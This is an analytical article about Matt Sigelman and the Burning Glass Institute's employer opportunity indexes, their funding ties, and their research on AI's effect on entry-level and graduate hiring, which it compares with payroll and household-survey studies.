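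The index compares people in the same occupation, because otherwise a software company would beat a supermarket on pay just by employing more programmers. To score Target on retention, the researchers measure how long its customer service representatives stay and compare that with the figure for other companies. They repeat this for Target's other occupations and average the results, giving more weight to the jobs it advertises most. The overall score covers hiring, pay, promotion, equal promotion by sex and race, and "culture," which here means retention and filling top jobs from within. Pay and promotion count double. The index leaves out occupations in which 70% or more of workers nationally have a degree.

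The best quarter of employers for retention kept 79% of their workers over three years, and the worst quarter kept 49%. Top earners at Coca-Cola were 3.8 times as likely as those at PepsiCo to have risen through the company. Sigelman and colleagues concluded that gaps between direct competitors were "clearly driven by differences in processes, policies, and culture," but their method can't establish that. For example, office managers at the top quarter of firms earned 2.3 times as much as those at the bottom quarter, but part of that gap may be because people with the same title do different work or live in more expensive cities.

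The institute and its partners have since extended the approach:

| Index | Employers | Workers | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 396 | 4.72 million | Online career histories, pay sites, advertisements |
| Britain, 2024 | 150 | Nearly 1 million | Online career histories |
| Singapore, 2025 | Almost 1,500 | About 1 million | Government employment records |
| United States, 2026 | 1,750 | More than 12 million | Online career histories |

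*The British Opportunity Index* (Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach as the American index. For example, it compared accountants at the supermarket chain Asda with accountants at BT. *The Economist* was a partner in the project.

The institute developed the Singapore index with the Ministry of Manpower and the Singapore University of Social Sciences, and Fuller also took part. The index is a bigger departure because it uses records of every company that pays into the country's compulsory savings scheme. It therefore doesn't depend on who has a LinkedIn profile, and it has actual wages instead of estimates. It covers firms with at least 100 resident employees, which together employ close to 45% of all resident employees.

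Even these records don't show promotions directly. Kang, Tan and colleagues, in *Singapore Opportunity Index Methodology*, count a pay rise as a promotion if it is at least twice the median rise for the occupation. If the typical accountant's pay grows by 4%, an accountant whose pay grows by 8% or more counts as promoted, even if the employer was only matching a rival's offer. Someone who takes on a bigger job for a small raise doesn't count. In January 2026 the government published the names of the top 300 employers and promised firms individual reports, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *300 Organisations Recognised in Inaugural Singapore Opportunity Index*.

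In March 2026 the American partners followed their index with Where You Work Matters, which rates individual jobs within each company. CarMax's financial analysts and Instacart's software engineers were among the top roles, according to Axios' *"Where You Work Matters" index rates employers on upward mobility* (2026). The institute found that the best and worst roles in the same company were 81 percentile points apart on average. Large differences between roles are a good reason to distrust a single score for a whole company, but the 81-point figure is weak evidence of them. The ratings cover about thirty roles per employer, and the gap between the best and worst of thirty would be very wide even if the scores were random.

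### Graduates and stalled careers

In 2024 the institute and Strada, Emsi's former owner, published *Talent Disrupted*, a study of what happens to people after they finish college. It combined the online career histories of tens of millions of graduates with census records. Its main finding was that 52% of graduates were underemployed a year after college, working in jobs that don't normally require a degree. The 52% figure appears in the institute's *News*, a digest of press coverage. In its own summary, the institute says that "about half" found a college-level job within a year.

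The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has generally reported a lower rate for recent graduates, around 40%. It counts a job as college-level if at least half the people in that occupation say a bachelor's degree is necessary. Its figure also covers graduates aged 22 to 27, many of whom have had several years to find a better job, so one would expect a lower rate than for people a year out of college.

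The choice of cutoff can matter as much as the timing. In the institute's 2024 hiring report, 56% of advertisements for facilities managers asked for a degree, but only 39% of people in the job had one. With a cutoff of one half, a graduate who manages an office building has a college-level job based on the advertisements but is underemployed based on the existing workforce. Reclassifying a few large occupations like this could noticeably change the national underemployment rate without any graduate changing jobs.

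*Sidetracked* (2026), which the institute produced with New York University's School of Professional Studies, looks at people further into their careers. It estimates from 1.3 million career histories that nearly one in four mid-career professionals has stalled, with a steady job but years of flat pay and no promotion. The average stalled software developer loses more than $43,000 over 15 years, or a little under $3,000 a year. The institute says that warning signs appear by the tenth year of a career, and that retraining for a related job with better prospects can cut the risk of stalling by as much as 86%, though people who retrain may be more ambitious to begin with. Estimated pay is a particular problem here, because a worker who gets raises without a new title could look stalled.

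### Who pays for the research

Walmart convened the Skills-First Workforce Initiative, a group of large American employers whose work the institute leads. In April 2025 the group published shared skills taxonomies for nine common roles. It later expanded them to cover 30 roles, which account for 35 million jobs, or a quarter of private-sector employment. It also offered grants of up to $100,000 to organizations that would build the taxonomies into hiring or training systems.

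There is a good case for letting employers lead this, because they know what the jobs involve and a shared list of skills is useless if they ignore it. But they also have an interest in how a job is defined, since leaving the harder parts of a cashier's work off the list makes it easier to pay cashiers less. The institute describes the members as employers and doesn't mention unions.

The institute also has ties to several of the employers it rates. Walmart was one of the leaders in the 2024 hiring report and came 77th in the 2023 index. Kiernan, Mamertino and colleagues (2025) thanked Walmart.org, the company's philanthropic arm, for supporting their research at the institute. Starbucks, which Howard Schultz used to run, came 81st in an index his foundation funded. Fuller's institute biography lists him as a director of the clothing company PVH, which was in the top quarter for promotion.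 The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, worked with the institute in 2025 and reported that its members paid more than other companies in over 80% of roles. The Roundtable doesn't say who paid for the analysis.

Companies can't opt out of the American index, though, and the 2024 report named Amazon and Bank of America among the firms whose hiring had barely changed. Funders may have more influence over which questions the institute asks. The institute's list of Sigelman's reports includes many on skills, credentials and company practices, but none with a title about unions or minimum wages, which also affect what workers without degrees earn. That may just reflect his own interests, which were much the same when he was selling data.

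## Public statements on AI and the start of careers

Most of Sigelman's recent interviews have been about AI, especially its effect on people starting their careers. In an earlier report, the Burning Glass Institute and SHRM, an association of human resources staff, expected generative AI to affect white-collar jobs in banking and technology most. In *Preparing for the Human Economy* (2024), his slides for a conference in Estonia, Sigelman predicted that AI would close off some career paths and open others. He and Fuller developed that idea the following year in a report with Fuller's Harvard project.

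### Which jobs become harder or easier to enter

In *The Expertise Upheaval* (2025), Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues argued that AI's effect on hiring depends on how people become good at their work. In some occupations, people learn by doing routine tasks for several years. If AI takes over those tasks, employers need fewer beginners. Other occupations require a hard-to-learn technical skill that keeps most people out, and if AI supplies that skill, employers can choose from a wider group of candidates.

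Fuller gave an example of the first kind to Charter, a publication about the future of work. A professional services firm found that about one in 200 of its recruits rose toward partnership exceptionally fast. Fuller estimated that AI could automate or augment 40 to 45% of its entry-level analysts' hours, so a firm that used to hire 200 might now hire 110. He worried that the one exceptional recruit would not be among them. If such recruits turn up at random, a class of 200 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a class of 110 has about a 42% chance.

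The firm could try to choose its hires better, but its fast movers had often been unusual hires. Fuller described a classics PhD who happened to get an interview with an office head who had also studied classics. He thought an AI program applying the firm's usual rules to résumés would have picked another business student.

His figure of 110 is probably too low, because it treats every affected hour as an hour saved, even though an analyst whose work AI augments is still working. The firm might also win more business if its analysis became cheaper.

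Fuller gave contract law as an example of a job that opens up. If a company has an AI system that covers the law in its jurisdiction and can compare a new contract with every earlier one on file, it has less reason to hire the graduate with the top grade in the contracts course. It might prefer someone who writes better, speaks another language or is more at ease with people. This opens the job to more law graduates, but not to people without a law degree, since a lawyer still needs a license.

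Fuller said the occupations that become harder to enter are those where beginners spend much of their time on tasks that AI already does well, and where experienced staff earn much more than new staff in the same role. He takes the pay gap as a sign that people learn a lot on the job. That is usually sensible, though a gap can also arise because weaker performers leave or because employers reward long service.

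The report's best-known figure, nearly 50 million affected US jobs, is the sum of the two groups. BHEF's *AI’s Impact on Early Talent*, from a forum of business and university leaders, gives 18 million workers in "growth roles," about 12% of the workforce, and 29 million in "mastery roles." Growth roles appear to be the ones that become harder to enter, because Fuller gave the same 12% for occupations with a steep pay gap. (The podcast page MINDWORKS's *AI’s Expertise Upheaval* has the labels the other way round.)

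The 50 million figure counts people working in affected occupations, not predicted job losses. About three in five of them are in occupations that should become easier to enter, which could mean more competition and lower pay for those already there. The figure also reflects what AI could do in 2025, and AI can do considerably more now.

Fuller told Charter that current AI makes expertise more valuable, because experts write more precise prompts and are more likely to notice when the AI has made something up. This doesn't fit well with his example of the contract lawyer, since a company that hires for charm over legal knowledge may get someone who can't tell when the system has misread a clause. He also said experts might eventually train their own replacements.

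### Fewer openings for graduates

The institute published a second report, *No Country for Young Grads*, in July 2025. Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025) argued that "for the first time in modern history" a bachelor's degree was no longer a reliable path to professional work. They blamed AI's takeover of junior tasks, leaner staffing and more cautious hiring since the pandemic, and a growing number of graduates. They also thought AI was speeding up changes that had other causes.

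Some of their evidence came from job-posting data. Recruiting Headlines' *Unemployment Rate Among Gen Z Grads Up Sharply* gives the share of advertisements in three fields that asked for three years' experience or less:

| Field | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 43% | 28% |
| Data analysis | 35% | 22% |
| Consulting | 41% | 26% |

Total job advertisements in these fields stayed level or grew, so employers had not simply stopped hiring. If the software total was level, employers posted about 35% fewer junior advertisements in 2024 than in 2018. But figures for only those two years can't show when the fall began. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by then technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and started laying people off.

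Levanon, the institute's chief economist, gave a second cause in *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, an interview with the human resources software company BambooHR. The supply of graduates has been growing faster than the number of graduate jobs, which would make professional work harder to find even if AI had no effect. It could also explain part of the fall in advertisements for junior jobs, because an employer with plenty of applicants can ask for more experience than the job needs.

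A surplus of graduates should hurt their job prospects in most fields, while AI should hurt them most in fields where it can do the work. The table covers only fields highly exposed to AI, so it can't separate the two effects. The On EdTech newsletter post *Many explanations are making premature analysis on recent grad unemployment* criticized the institute and others for settling on a structural explanation too early.

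The claim about modern history is also hard to reconcile with the institute's own *Talent Disrupted*. The career histories in that study came from the previous decade, so about half of graduates were already not getting a college-level job promptly before generative AI was in wide use.

### Automation and augmentation in the same jobs

Sigelman's next report on AI, *Beyond the Binary* (Sigelman, Francis and colleagues, 2026), was less gloomy. It used the skills employers were asking for to examine whether AI was automating jobs, by doing tasks in a worker's place, or augmenting them, by making the worker better at a task. Demand was falling for skills exposed to automation and rising for skills exposed to augmentation, and the same jobs often involved both. The CHRO Association's *New data finds AI is reshaping jobs not replacing them*, written for heads of human resources, quotes the report's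 example of a project manager, whose scheduling AI automates and whose strategic work it can improve.

Occupations more exposed to automation also tended to be more exposed to augmentation, with a correlation of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. Roofers, for example, have little exposure to either, while financial analysts have a lot of exposure to both. This overlap is a good reason not to sort occupations into winners and losers. It is not very surprising, however, because both measures partly reflect how much of a job consists of handling information.

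The correlation also doesn't show whether the number of financial analysts will rise or fall, which depends partly on how much more analysis clients buy once it is cheaper. It doesn't show how the effects divide between junior and senior staff either. If AI builds the junior analyst's spreadsheets and improves the senior analyst's advice, the occupation scores high on both measures while beginners find it harder to get in.

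Some coverage was more reassuring than this evidence justifies. The *Financial Times* cited the report in an article headed "Don't fear the AI 'jobpocalypse'." The institute's summary of the article (Burning Glass Institute, *FT*, 2026) says the research showed that AI was changing the demand for skills more than it was eliminating work. Data on the skills listed in job advertisements can support the claim about demand, but employment figures are needed to support the claim about eliminated work.

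### The NPR interview and "Fewer Rungs, New Bridges"

On November 23, 2026, Steve Inskeep interviewed Sigelman on NPR's *Morning Edition*. They discussed a new report indicating that AI was already squeezing the job market for young people, according to the program's description, *AI is making it hard for young people to find work* (Martin, 2026). The description doesn't name the report, but it was probably *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which comes first in the Burning Glass Institute's list of Sigelman's reports and has a subtitle on the same theme.

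According to that subtitle, AI is making office careers harder to start but also creating new ways to move between jobs, at least for people able to use them. NPR's headline was broader, since many young people work in shops, restaurants and hospitals rather than offices.

The new routes resemble the skill adjacency, or overlap in skills between jobs, that Sigelman described to Congress in 2021. His 2024 slides applied this idea to AI. As AI changes the skills each job requires, some jobs become more alike and moving between them gets easier. But the administrative assistant in his testimony already had a job and the skills from it. Someone who can't get a first office job has far fewer skills to transfer, so new routes between jobs don't make up for having fewer ways to start a career.

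### Whether his two claims fit together

Sigelman argues that AI has so far changed how people work more than whether they work, but that hiring is moving toward people with experience. *Beyond the Binary* makes both points, reporting that entry-level hiring has fallen sharply in fields exposed to AI while employment overall has been resilient.

Both claims can be true, at least for a time. For example, a company with 100 programmers might lose ten each year and normally replace them with six beginners and four experienced people. If it hires ten experienced people one year instead, it still has 100 programmers, and those who stayed have kept their jobs and perhaps use AI all day. But six beginners who would have started there have to look elsewhere.

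Companies can't all do this indefinitely, because experienced programmers retire and nobody would be training new ones. They would eventually have to pay more for experience, hire beginners again or manage with fewer people. Sigelman's first claim also describes people who already have jobs better than it describes graduates looking for one.

Drawing on research with the institute, NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, reported that employers wanted early-career staff with two to three years' experience. In an earlier Futuro Health interview (*Matt Sigelman, President of Burning Glass Institute*), Sigelman said that AI agents might do most low-skilled entry-level work, and that educators would then have to prepare people to start in the middle of the career ladder.

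### What he wants schools and employers to do

Sigelman thinks schools should still teach some of what AI does well. In February 2026 the institute and aiEDU, a nonprofit concerned with AI in schools, published *Which Skills Matter Now?*, which estimated AI's effect on 1,000 workplace skills and related the results to 140 high school learning objectives. It recommended teaching some skills in more depth, changing how schools teach others, spending less time on some and leaving the rest as they are. In the joint press release, Sigelman said many core subjects would be "more critical to master than ever," and gave writing, mathematical reasoning and research as examples.

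According to the report, students need to understand a subject to direct an AI tool and judge what it produces. A student who has never learned to construct an argument will have trouble seeing that an AI-written essay lacks one. The report also advised schools to assess how students think, since a polished essay no longer shows that they can write one. This would help students use AI but wouldn't give them the two or three years' experience that employers told NPower they wanted.

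They need employers for that. *The Expertise Upheaval* advised companies to reorganize their teams, create new ways for beginners to start and recruit from a wider group. Fuller suggested using simulations to teach some of what junior staff used to learn from routine work. He also imagined an AI tutor that had information about an employee's job and calendar and asked the employee questions without being prompted. It might detect that someone was spending all day on email and neglecting an important long-term task. NPower's report looked at registered apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they train.

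Companies may agree with this advice and still leave the training to others, because an employer who pays to train a beginner can lose that person to a competitor three years later. The Burning Glass Institute studied Colorado, which has invested heavily in work experience for high school students, and found that employers there posted one internship open to these students for every 27 graduates between 2018 and 2024. The main constraint was employers' willingness to offer places, not students' interest. The institute suggested, among other things, making more use of the part-time jobs that 45,000 of the state's high school students already have.

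Sigelman also wants better routes into work that AI is unlikely to take over. "We know which jobs are resistant to automation," he told humanistxyz, in *The Most Durable Jobs in the AI Era*, adding that nobody had worked out how to get people into them. In its research on British technicians, for example, the institute counts their jobs among the most resistant to AI, yet more than a third of the technician roles central to the country's industrial strategy face severe shortages. The institute proposed recruiting more women as apprentices, because women hold less than 5% of the jobs in most of the shortage occupations.

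### Two independent studies

Job advertisements show what employers ask for, so a fall in junior advertisements is only indirect evidence about young people's jobs. Payroll records are more direct. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, and adjusted for changes at each firm so that company-wide staff cuts wouldn't look like an effect of AI.

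They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Pay changed little.

In the August 2026 version of the study, employment in this age group was down about 11% in the most exposed occupations and up about 10% in the least exposed. The earlier 16% figure was a relative decline, so the 11% does not show an improvement. A simple comparison with the least exposed group puts the newer relative decline at about 19%.

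This supports Sigelman's view that AI is making it harder to start in certain occupations while experienced people keep their jobs. It also suggests that Levanon's surplus of graduates isn't a sufficient explanation, because a surplus alone wouldn't obviously hit the most exposed occupations hardest. But the study qualifies *Beyond the Binary*, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates work. Most exposed occupations may involve both automation and augmentation, but which one predominates still seems to matter for jobs.

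In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, for June to August 2026. Unemployment among new graduates is always high in summer, so they compared these months with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in any of these comparisons.

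The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking, which could hide discouraged graduates. When Fairlie and Wu included these people, recent graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely.

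Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Suppose 300 young people work in the most exposed occupations and 330 in the least exposed. An 11% fall in the first group removes 33 jobs, and a 10% rise in the second adds 33. Total employment stays the same, and unemployment need not change, even though it has become much harder to start as a programmer. The payroll study also includes young workers without degrees, whom Fairlie and Wu used only for comparison. A household survey reaches relatively few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment.

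Fairlie and Wu's results fit Sigelman's narrower point about office careers better than they fit NPR's headline or the claim that graduates face a new kind of crisis. But they don't fully test his point, because the household survey counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop as employed. Payroll data may count the same person toward growth in less exposed work. Underemployment figures would be a better test, especially if they tracked graduates who applied for exposed jobs and didn't get them.
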